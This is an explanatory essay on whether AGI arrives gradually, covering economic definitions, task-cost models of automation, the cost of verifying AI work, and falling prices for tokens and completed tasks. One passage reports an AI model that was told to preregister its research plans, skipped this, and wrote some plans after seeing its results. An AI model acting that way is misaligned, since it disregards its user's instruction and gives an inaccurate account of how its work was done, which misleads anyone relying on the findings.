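# Whether AGI arrives gradually, as machines become cheaper than people at most cognitive tasks

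## What it means to say AGI would arrive gradually

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most or all of the cognitive work people do for pay. Definitions differ, sometimes widely, but they have had an economic element from early on. In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud defined AGI as systems that could be used in almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind, according to *AGI* by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term from 2002 to distinguish research on broadly capable machines from work on narrow ones, as jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* recounts. The large AI companies later adopted AGI as their goal.

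Some people picture AGI as an event, in which somebody builds a system and the world is different afterward. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser gives two examples from fiction. HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* went into operation on 12 January 1992, and the date for Skynet in the *Terminator* films is 29 August 1997. He compares these with 3 September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test.

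The arrival of AGI would once have had legal consequences too. jasmi.news relays a report that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems able to earn $100 billion in profits, and adds that declaring AGI would have ended Microsoft's right to use the technology. A fixed term has since replaced that trigger, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

On the gradual view, machines become cheaper than people at one cognitive task after another, until at some point they do most of them. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" that suits this view because it tracks the fraction of human jobs machines can do acceptably. By this measure AGI arrives over a period as the fraction rises, and the day it passes "most" may look much like the day before. The essay on jasmi.news contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a country either has or lacks, and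 predicts that AGI will come "in fits and starts". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy goes further and expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will find the turning point even afterwards, as 吴 (2026) reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*.

Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", which seems to support the gradual picture: if nothing special happens to intelligence at that level, there is no reason to expect a sudden change as machines pass it. The human level is less arbitrary in the economy, because employers would otherwise pay a person and so might switch to a machine when it matches human ability and the human wage. But they would switch task by task, and there is no obvious reason for every task to switch in the same year. Whether many tasks might switch at about the same time is part of an older dispute over slow and fast "takeoff", the period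 in which AI goes from doing a small part of cognitive work to doing all of it or more.

### Jobs, tasks and instances

Talk of AI "taking jobs" mixes up jobs, tasks and instances of tasks. A lawyer who handles contracts at a mid-sized company, for example, has a job made up of many tasks, or types of work (the numbers that follow are made up). She reviews suppliers' contracts, drafts new ones, looks up points of law, negotiates by phone, advises managers and occasionally inspects a warehouse the company wants to lease. All of these except the warehouse inspection are cognitive tasks, which a person can do with no physical action beyond using a computer or speaking. An instance is one performance of a task, such as reviewing one contract, which she does 400 times a year.

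Now the company buys an AI system. It handles 250 routine contracts from start to finish, which is automation. On another 100, it marks up the doubtful clauses and the lawyer decides what to do about them, which takes her twenty minutes instead of an hour. This is augmentation, because the AI makes the person doing the instance more productive. She reviews the last 50 alone.

The word "most" is ambiguous in any definition of AGI. In the contract review example, AI has automated 62.5% of the instances and been involved in 87.5%, but the reviewer still has that task and the rest of her job. One reader, in a discussion thread copied on frontpage, asks whether "most" means most of the time spent, most of the tasks, most of the value, or most of the job descriptions. The reader notes that a software company that used AI to cut 60% of its developers would have automated most of the hours and expense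 of development, but every job description would remain.

Real cases are also messier than the lawyer's. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to find an open question in his field and write a paper on it. The model chose a question, found the data and wrote a 182-page paper. Mollick estimates that this would have taken months of human work, and it took under an hour of his own time. He had asked the model to register its plans in advance, but it didn't, and it wrote some of them after it already had results. No human, including Mollick, had fully checked the findings. AI did nearly all of the project's tasks, but we can't tell whether the paper is usable until someone checks it.

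### Four things that can be gradual or sudden

"AGI will arrive gradually" could mean gradual change in what AI can do, in what it does more cheaply than people, in what people use it for, or in output and jobs. One of these can change quickly while another barely changes.

AI ability can jump from one model to the next. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. On the same test set-up, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With OpenAI software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves, Astra reached 99.9%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, called the model a "step-function change" in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both models come from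 one company, so the step for the field as a whole, though still large, may have been smaller.

The machine caught up with people on this task while people remained far cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, or roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. At that rate, $18,800 would buy about 1,470 human attempts, many times the number of games in the set. Nobody solves these puzzles for a living, so the comparison is only an illustration.

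A task can also shift from people to AI without the AI becoming more capable. Suppose an AI system can review a contract acceptably for $55, while a lawyer's time costs $50. If computing gets cheaper and the AI's review now costs $45, the work shifts to the AI. If AI is only slightly more expensive than people at many tasks, a modest price cut shifts them all at once. A commenter in the thread on frontpage says that an AI nearly as good as an average Harvard graduate would be a scientific curiosity at $5 million a year, but that at $50,000 a year "everything changes really fast".

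Adoption tends to be slower than either. Electricity took decades to spread, as jasmi.news points out, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base much of their case for AI as a "normal technology" on such delays. The lawyer's company has to buy the system, test it, and decide who is responsible if it misses a clause.

Output and jobs can change for reasons that have little to do with AI performing tasks. US gross domestic product grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) attributes part of that growth to the AI building boom. Investment in computers and related equipment rose 37.4%. But a data centre counts as investment as soon as a firm pays for it, whether or not its machines are ever used for tasks such as reviewing contracts. Imported chips are subtracted when GDP is calculated, which offsets some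 of the effect. Output can also stay flat while AI use rises, if the tasks AI does are held up by tasks it cannot do.

Distinguishing the four quantities resolves some of the disagreement about AGI's arrival. Brockman was talking about what a model can do and Karpathy about growth, so both could be right.

### What the economic definitions leave open

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not mention price, so a system that outperformed every accountant would count towards the total even if it cost ten times as much and hardly anyone used it. "Economically valuable work" includes plumbing and surgery as well as office work, so the bar appears higher than in definitions limited to cognitive tasks. "Highly autonomous" excludes systems that only help people do their work. OpenAI does not say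 how to measure "most". The company now seems to rely on the idea less, since the principles it published in April 2026 give AGI a smaller place than the charter did, as heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, defines AGI as the point when most purely cognitive labour is automatable at better quality, speed and cost than humans can manage. Including cost brings this definition much closer to the gradual picture. "Most" is still vague, and "automatable" refers to what could happen, so the definition could be met for years while the economy had hardly begun to reorganise. The definition is also oddly strict, because AI must beat humans on all three counts, whereas employers make trade-offs. An AI that reviews contracts slightly worse than a lawyer, at a hundredth of the price,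 wouldn't meet the definition but might well get the work. FutureSearch adopted this wording to line up forecasts by different people, and concedes that for some of them it is "a bit of a stretch".

Some readers on frontpage objected that price has no place in a definition of intelligence. If Einstein would only work for $5 million a year, he would be a poor choice for routine programming but still a genius. The author replied that an AGI costing $1 million a day would be "a huge deal" but would have different effects from a cheap one. The objection is fair as a point about intelligence, but the author has the stronger argument about how AGI would arrive in an economy, because price determines how many tasks move from people to machines.

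In *Toward a Definition of AGI*, Dan Shipper, who heads the media company Every, says AGI will have arrived when it makes economic sense to keep an AI agent (a system that acts on its own towards a goal) running continuously. This definition doesn't compare AI with people. Shipper thinks OpenAI's target will always move further away, because people will invent new work to do alongside AI, and AI will then have to master that work too. Such changes in human work do make it hard to measure a share of it. Shipper argues that his own threshold is binary and irreversible, and that anyone can observe whether it has been reached.

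Users would cross the threshold at different times. Running an agent continuously will be worth the money for a trading firm before it is for a dentist, so the data would show a rising share of users doing it. A mediocre agent could also reach the threshold if computing is cheap, and one commenter on the essay remarked that servers and fridges are always on too.

Other economic definitions are based on results, such as one in METR's overview that equates AGI with 10% growth in world output. METR's own working definition is AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including months-long projects. This requires more breadth and skill than FutureSearch's definition but leaves out price.

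ARC Prize, by contrast, defines AGI by ability alone. A system qualifies if it can learn every skill that people can, from no more experience than they need. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, has little interest in the automation of ordinary tasks because he thinks memorisation can achieve it. Many narrow products, each good at one kind of office work, might together satisfy FutureSearch's definition without any general learner existing. A general learner could also exist for years without satisfying that definition, if it cost more than any employer would pay.

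| Definition | What it tracks | It could be met while… |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Ability | people remain cheaper at most of the work |
| FutureSearch | Ability and cost | few firms have put AI to use |
| Every (Shipper) | Cost, visible through use | AI does only a small part of cognitive work |
| 10% growth, listed by METR | Output | people still do many cognitive tasks |
| ARC Prize | Ability to learn | no employer would pay for the system |

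### Where things stood in late 2026

Astra's scores on several hard tests are nearly perfect. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 100% on a computer-security test, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It does much worse on tests that resemble ordinary work. The AGI Society lists 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks.

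ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, pointing out that its own test games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but already general. Mollick called the newer Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, and only for intellectual work done on a computer, which he notes is one task among many in most jobs.

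The labour market has changed little by comparison. US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026 and had stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% since March, according to The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026). Professional and business services, a sector with many cognitive jobs, added 70,000 jobs that month, compared with an average of 15,000 a month over the previous year. Young people entering the workforce can struggle to find a job, but Hindustan Times' *US adds 165,000 jobs in October, unemployment rate dips to 4.1%* (2026) describes a market in which employers neither fire nor hire much, and AI is at most one possible cause.

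Productivity figures are harder to interpret. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports the rise in output per hour in US business outside farming in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous cycle. That period begins three years before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot account for all of the improvement. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. One would expect the share to fall if machines were taking over paid work, but it can fall for many other reasons.

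## When a machine is cheaper than a person at a task

Economists who study automation usually work with tasks rather than whole jobs. In their models, each task goes to whichever of labour and capital can do it at the lower cost. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, trace this approach back to an article on machines and growth that Joseph Zeira published in 1998. In its simplest form, a firm gives task i to a machine if

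r / K(i) < w / L(i)

The right side, w/L(i), is the cost of having a person do the task once, where w is the hourly cost of employing the person and L(i) is how many times they complete the task in an hour. The left side, r/K(i), is the same calculation for the machine, where r is its hourly cost and K(i) is how many times it completes the task in an hour. A clerk who costs $30 an hour and enters ten invoices costs $3 an invoice. A program that costs $2 an hour and enters only four costs 50 cents an invoice, so the employer uses the program even though it is slower. If the machine can't do the task to an acceptable standard, K(i) is zero and no price is low enough to make the machine worth using.

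The rule describes what a cost-minimising firm would choose, but real firms can take years to act on it. The wage can also change as automation spreads. In the model in *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), firms eventually automate every task if capital is cheap enough relative to wages. Otherwise, automation makes production with labour cheaper, which gives firms less reason to automate further tasks and more reason to create new tasks for people. Which outcome AI leads to depends partly on how cheap it becomes, and computing is only part of its cost.

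### What AI costs in full

Somebody usually has to check what an AI system produces and redo the work when it is wrong. Before the first real instance, the firm also has to connect the system to its files, write instructions and test it. AI's all-in cost per instance is therefore

c + v + f × h + S / N

where c is the cost of computing for one attempt, v is the cost of checking it, f is the fraction of attempts that fail, h is the cost of doing the instance by hand, S is the cost of set-up, and N is the number of instances over which the firm spreads the set-up. AI is past the break-even point when the sum is less than h.

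Suppose a contract review costs $120 by hand, while an AI attempt costs $4 in computing and $25 to check. Suppose also that 30% of AI attempts fail and a lawyer redoes them, and that set-up costs $20,000.

| Cost per contract | 1,000 contracts | 200 contracts | 1,000 contracts, computing ten times cheaper | 1,000 contracts, 10% of attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $4 | $4 | $0.40 | $4 |
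| Checking | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Redoing failures | $36 | $36 | $36 | $12 |
| Set-up | $20 | $100 | $20 | $20 |
| **AI, all-in** | **$85** | **$165** | **$81.40** | **$61** |
| By hand | $120 | $120 | $120 | $120 |

The break-even point is 364 contracts, so the same model at the same price is cheaper than a person for a company with 1,000 contracts and more expensive for one with 200. Large and small companies could therefore switch to AI years apart. This is one reason the share of work that AI can do cost-effectively might rise gradually even if its abilities improved in a jump.

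Computing has been getting cheaper quickly, but a tenfold fall in its price saves only $3.60 a contract here, while cutting failures from 30% to 10% saves $24. Cheaper computing could save more than fewer failures would for an AI agent that runs for days on one problem, or for something like the $18,800 run on ARC-AGI-3, where computing is a much larger part of the bill.

Lawyers' time makes up $61 of the $85 cost of an AI review. If lawyers' pay fell by half, a review by hand would cost $60 and an AI review $54.50, so the saving would shrink from $35 to $5.50. If pay fell by 60%, the AI review would cost slightly more than the review by hand, at $48.40 against $48. Lower wages can therefore shift a task back to people, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, but the effect is weaker when wages make up much of the cost of using AI.

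### Estimates for computer vision

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, applied the cost comparison to computer vision, software that interprets images. Earlier studies of "AI exposure" had mostly counted the tasks AI might be able to do, without estimating whether it would be worth paying for. Svanberg and colleagues started from O\*NET, a US government database of more than 19,000 tasks, and picked out 420 that depend on looking at something, such as interpreting medical scans or checking that a tray holds the right items.

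They then surveyed people familiar with each task about how accurate the work has to be, and estimated what it would cost to build a system that accurate. Building one cost $1.765 million in engineering, and maintaining it cost another $242,840 a year, before data and computing. They compared the total over five years with what US firms of different sizes pay people to do the same task.

Some tasks that a machine could do are still cheaper for a person to do. In one example, a bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, and they spend about 6% of their effort checking the quality of ingredients. A camera with the right software might do that instead, but the bakery would save only about $14,000 a year, which wouldn't cover the maintenance.

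Most firms were in the bakery's position. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming, and the tasks worth automating made up only 23% of that, or about 0.4% of all pay. Even a firm as big as Walmart could not profitably automate 15% of its vision tasks. When Svanberg and colleagues varied their cost assumptions one at a time, the share worth automating never rose above 33%. It rose to 49% when they assumed free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, and to 88% when they assumed the whole country shared a single system for each task.

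Their results also give a reason to expect gradual change. For some tasks in some firms, a system would have to cost less than $1,000 to be worthwhile, while for others it could cost more than $100 million. Because these break-even points are so spread out, each halving of the price adds only the next band of tasks, and the share of exposed pay worth automating rises roughly linearly only if costs fall exponentially. In their simulation, if system costs halve every year, that share reaches half by 2026, but people are still cheaper at some vision tasks in 2042, when costs have fallen about a millionfold. If costs fall by 10% a year instead, the share is still below half in 2042.

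But the rise may not be smooth at first. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by some of the same researchers, describes a disruptive first phase, in which firms automate tasks that are already worth automating, and a slower second phase that depends on cheaper AI or new business models.

These numbers are now best treated as historical, although Daron Acemoglu later used the 23% in a well-known forecast of AI's effect on productivity. They are based on a firm having to fine-tune a vision system, which means training an existing model further on the firm's own images. About 40% of the tasks also needed higher accuracy than anything in the cost data, so the researchers had to extrapolate.

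A baker today could photograph a tray of fruit and ask a general-purpose model whether the fruit has spoiled, with almost no set-up. Where the answer is reliable enough, the calculation for a nationally shared system is probably more accurate than the one for a firm building its own. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models would displace specialised ones. For example, a manufacturer in one of their case studies wanted software to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, but outside developers were unlikely to have the images needed. They also expected language systems to transfer between settings better than vision systems, so set-up may be a smaller obstacle for contract review than for the bakery.

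### Why firms might automate only part of a task

Svanberg and colleagues treated automation as all or nothing. A system either matched the people who did a task or was of no use. Li and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, instead let the firm choose how accurate its system should be and leave the remaining work to people. One can write the firm's cost for a task as

(1 − δ × r) × W + κ

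where W is the cost of doing the whole task by hand, δ is the fraction of the work that is visual, r is the fraction of the visual work that AI saves, and κ is the cost of the AI. A more accurate system raises both r and κ, and the firm picks the accuracy that makes the total smallest.

Li and colleagues find r by measuring how much uncertainty the AI removes. Suppose a biologist is identifying an animal from 500 possible species, and an AI system narrows the choice to five, leaving the biologist to decide among them. The paper assumes that working time falls in proportion to the uncertainty, citing psychology experiments in which people take longer to respond when there are more possible answers. That seems reasonable for sorting pictures, but it is less obvious for a radiologist, who may need to study the whole scan even when the list of likely diagnoses is short.

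The last increments of accuracy cost the most. AI models improve predictably with more training data, more training steps and greater size, but each addition helps less than the one before. Li and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning an image model under 80 combinations of data, size and difficulty. On a task with two possible answers, a small system saved 80% of the visual labour. A larger system, with four times the data, five times the training steps and twenty times the size, saved 91% but took about a hundred times as much computation to train. From there, increasing all three inputs by another 10% would raise the labour saved by less than half a percent.

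A firm might automate only part of a task even when automating all of it would be cheaper than using people. In another invented example, a firm pays people $1 million to do a task. An AI system that does all of the work costs $900,000. One that does 80% costs $200,000, or $400,000 including the people who do the rest, so partial automation is the cheapest option. Now suppose that a supplier can use the same systems to serve ten such firms, which together pay people $10 million, and that running costs are negligible. Partial automation then costs $2.2 million, including the people, while full automation still costs $900,000. Automating the last 20% is worthwhile when enough customers share the cost.

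The estimates in the 2026 paper show the same reversal. If each firm builds its own system, 10.8% of the pay for visual work is worth automating, 8.4% partially and 2.4% fully. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small. If all firms in an industry group share a system, the total rises to 96.7%. If the whole economy shares one, it reaches 99.6%, and full automation accounts for 95.8%.

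Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their estimates support this much better for firms that build their own systems than for firms that buy from a common supplier. They call sharing a system within an industry the realistic near-term case and sharing one across the economy an upper bound. Even in the industry case, systems that partly automate a task do 93.4% of its visual work on average, which leaves little for people.

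Computer vision also tends to save less labor when the work is more varied. At the industry level, it could take over about 24% of the working time of airport security screeners, almost all of it through full automation, because most of their tasks involve choosing between a handful of categories. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on visual tasks, but these involve more than 250 categories, and AI would save less than half of that time, only through partial automation.

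The drop from 23% in the 2024 paper to 10.8% in the 2026 one reflects a change in method more than in prices, so it does not mean that AI became less competitive. Li and colleagues count only the visual part of each task and only the labour the AI saves. They take their engineering, data and computing costs from the earlier paper, and they ran their survey in late 2023. Neither estimate shows what general-purpose models could do economically in late 2026. Both also cover a small part of the economy, since even with economy-wide sharing, the pay for tasks worth automating with computer vision is below 4% of the US total.

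### Whether checking has to stay expensive

Checking and redoing work made up most of the cost in the contract example. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical working paper, argue that checking will become the main limit on what AI adds to the economy. They line up all tasks between 0 and 1 and give each task i a cost to automate, c_A(i), and a cost to verify, c_H(i). Two integrals then measure the share of tasks that are cheap to automate and the share that are cheap to verify:

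m_A = ∫₀¹ 1[c_A(i) < w] di

m_H = ∫₀¹ 1[c_H(i) < B] di

The expression 1[…] equals one if the condition in the brackets holds for a task and zero if it doesn't, so each integral gives the fraction of tasks that meet its condition. As before, w is the human wage, and B is the most that anyone would pay to have the output checked. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on the expert's pay and experience, and on how long mistakes take to appear. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad venture-capital investment can take years to recognize.

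Catalini and colleagues call the difference, m_A − m_H, the "measurability gap". If 60% of tasks are cheap to automate (m_A) and 40% are cheap to verify (m_H), the gap is 20 percentage points. This can understate the problem, because the tasks that are cheap to verify may not be the ones that are cheap to automate. If only 30% of tasks are both, another 30% are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Subtracting the overlap, which the paper defines as a third integral, from m_A therefore gives a better measure of the tasks at risk.

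The paper predicts that the gap will widen because computing gets cheaper and experts' time does not. Automation may also remove the junior work through which people become experts, leaving fewer people able to check the work. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the paper does not estimate either share from data, so its prediction depends on its assumptions about costs.

Even when checking AI's work is expensive, a firm may still give AI the task and skip the check. In the contract example, an unchecked AI review costs $24, including set-up, and 30% of the reviews are bad. Whether skipping the check is profitable depends on how much damage a bad review does and who pays for it. The share of work that AI does could therefore grow faster than the share it does well.

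Having AI do the checking could make it cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues object that an AI checker is likely to have the same blind spots as the AI it checks, and so creates false confidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company with 1,000 contracts adds a second AI for $4 a contract. It flags 40% of the reviews, including nine out of ten of the bad ones, and a lawyer checks only those. The total cost falls from $85 to $70.40 a contract, saving $14,600 across all the contracts, but 30 bad reviews get through. The second AI is worth having only if the bad reviews it misses cost the company less than about $490 each on average.

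Now suppose the second AI shares many of the first one's blind spots and catches only half of the bad reviews. The recorded cost falls further, to $56 a contract, because the company doesn't redo reviews it doesn't know are bad. The company appears to have saved money, but 150 bad reviews have gone out. Savings are therefore a poor way to judge AI checkers. The checkers may still work, because the overlap in blind spots varies and a company can measure it.

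The company can have lawyers check a random sample of the reviews that the second AI has passed. Checking 200 of them costs $5,000, or $5 for each of the company's 1,000 contracts. If the company later handles 100,000 contracts, a sample of 200 still gives about as good an estimate of the error rate, and costs 5 cents a contract. Human checking therefore doesn't have to grow in proportion to the AI's output.

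Human checking is also imperfect. Li and colleagues cite work by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, which found that the best way to divide cases between people and AI is to leave those where the AI is confident to the AI and send the uncertain ones to people. Also showing people the AI's predictions added little, because they gave the predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI seemed confident. A lawyer who reads hundreds of mostly correct AI reviews might also become less careful, which would make the $25 check less valuable than it appears.

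The way Catalini and colleagues define verification is also a problem. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program has to pass an automatic test, they reclassify it as execution, which AI can do. Verification is then by definition the checking that nobody has yet worked out how to measure, so it is unsurprising that it needs people. The more important question is how much of this checking there is. They accept that better tools for observing AI systems could make human checking cheaper.

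The cost of checking seems most likely to fall where mistakes show up quickly and do limited damage, as in much routine programming. It will probably stay high where mistakes are rare, serious and slow to appear. A sample of 200 contracts would almost certainly miss an error that occurs in one contract in 10,000, and the company might not learn of a badly drafted liability clause until someone sues.

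## How fast AI is getting cheaper

When people say that AI is getting cheaper, they usually mean the price of computing, which is often a small part of the total cost of a task. They may mean the price of a token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word, from a model of a given ability. They may also mean the price of completing a task, such as reviewing a contract, to a given standard, or the price of running the best available model on a hard problem. In recent years, tokens and completed tasks have become much cheaper at a fixed level of ability, while runs of the best models have become more expensive.

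The cost of a task can fall by less than the price of a token, because a newer model may use more tokens on the task. Suppose a company uses a model to review contracts. The price of a token falls tenfold in a year, but the new model reasons at greater length and uses four times as many tokens per review. The computing cost of each review then falls by 60%. If the company also has the model review every contract twice and compares the results, its computing cost per contract falls by only 20%.

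### The price of a token

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured how quickly the price of matching leading models' scores on six benchmarks fell over three years. The price of tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 at PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, the yearly fall ranged from ninefold to 900-fold, but the fastest falls came in the last year of the data and might not persist. Stanford's AI Index estimated that the price of a million tokens at the level of the older GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

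Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. (A 40% fall leaves three-fifths of the price, while a 40-fold fall leaves a fortieth.) Zhu used a method that statisticians developed for computers, whose quality also changes quickly:

log p = α + βθ + δ

Here p is a model's listed price per token, θ is its ability as estimated from many benchmarks, β is how much more the market charges for greater ability, α is a constant, and δ is a separate term for each month. Changes in δ show how prices move when ability is held constant. Companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and tend instead to release a better one at a similar price, so an index that tracks each model's own price fell by only 7% a year.

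The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and there was no clear fall from January to July 2026. The estimate also depends on which benchmarks are included. Six of the ten that Zhu used to link older and newer models showed signs that their questions might have leaked into training data, and leaving them out reduced the estimated fall to 29% a year.

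Zhu's and Epoch's estimates differ partly because they count different models' prices. Epoch followed the cheapest model that reached a given score, while Zhu averaged over the market, giving a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as a popular one. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found that prices fell about sevenfold a year with equal weights and 21-fold when the most-used models counted for more. But weighting can't explain the whole difference, because even the lowest prices for models above two fixed levels of ability fell by only 37% and 57% a year in Zhu's full data. Epoch's figures also start earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast.

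An employer deciding who should review contracts will look for the cheapest model that can do the job, not the average model. Epoch's approach is therefore better suited to comparing machines with people, as long as benchmark scores are a good guide to whether a model can do the job.

### The price of a completed task

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The benchmarks covered PhD-level science, competition mathematics and software engineering. The paper calculates price by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used to complete the benchmark, and focuses on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Software engineering is the closest of the three subjects to paid work, but its estimate is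 the least certain because it rests on 19 models.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is lower than most of Epoch's token figures partly because newer models tend to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they can cost more per question even when they cost less per token. Gundlach and colleagues also started later and included many more models per benchmark. The rate of decline also varies with the level of ability. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

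*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a later Epoch study, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The study looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). It could use any model, reasoning setting and token budget, which may be one reason it found a faster fall than Gundlach and colleagues did.

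The study's best-known example is extreme. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on the science questions for about $0.30 a question in January 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 in mid-2026. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calls this a roughly 725-fold decline in under 18 months, which is more than 80-fold a year. The usual pace is much slower and seems to decline with time. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi* reports that the fall began at 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year, and slowed after two years to 32% a quarter, or just under fivefold a year. On some benchmarks, the cost stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

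Zhu also tried to estimate the price of a completed task, but concluded that the data do not establish a fall. One version of the index fell and two rose, and every interval included zero change. The main problem is that the counts of tokens per task come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest for some score in Epoch's study. Zhu therefore withdrew a per-task result from an earlier version of the paper, and says the new figures cannot test Epoch's 13-fold estimate. The figures are also not evidence that tasks have stopped getting cheaper.

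These estimates imply very different times for tasks to shift to machines. Suppose the computing for a task costs a hundred times too much today. The last column below shows how long it would take to become affordable at each rate.

| Study | Price | Period | Change per year | Years to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest token at a fixed score | Three years to 2025 | 9- to 900-fold fall | 0.7 to 2.1 |
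| Zhu | Average token at fixed ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% fall | 9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark run at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold fall | 2 to 2.9 |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13-fold fall | 1.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark run by a frontier model | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3- to 18-fold rise | – |

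All of these rates might overstate how fast AI is getting cheaper. Companies often make cheap models by distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle on other tasks. A small model that matches o3 on multiple-choice science questions may not match it at reviewing a contract with an unusual clause.

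### The best models and the human wage

The last row of the table shows a rise because developers and users spend the savings on larger models and longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the puzzle benchmark. They also estimate that scores on the science questions would have risen about half as fast if the price per run had stayed constant.

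If the best models keep getting more expensive to run, AI might be able to do a task long before it is cheaper than a person. The philosopher Toby Ord examined this in December 2025 in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a chart from METR. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, here 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. Ord divided what a model costs to run on a task of that length by the number of hours, which gave him an hourly cost he could compare with the $120 an hour that METR's chart implied for a human software engineer.

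The agents' lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to $40, for o3. But they cost much more near the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

These rates look worse once failures are included. An attempt by GPT-5 at a 45-minute task cost about $10, while an engineer would charge $90. If half the attempts fail and an engineer redoes them, the average cost is $55 before any checking, so the agent is still worth using. On a two-hour task, an attempt cost $240, the same as the engineer, and the same failure rate raises the average to $360, which is $120 more than having the engineer do the task from the start.

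Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that practical uses would lag further and further behind METR's trend. He was cautious about the dollar figures because METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and its estimates might have been several times too high.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a reply in 2026 that came to the opposite conclusion. It found that the cost of AI relative to a person doing the same task had not risen from one frontier model to the next. Longer tasks cost more in total because they involve more work, but among the tasks that models completed, the longer ones did not cost more relative to a person. Time horizons still doubled about every three months when Redwood capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, which would be $3.75 an hour using Ord's figure for an engineer.

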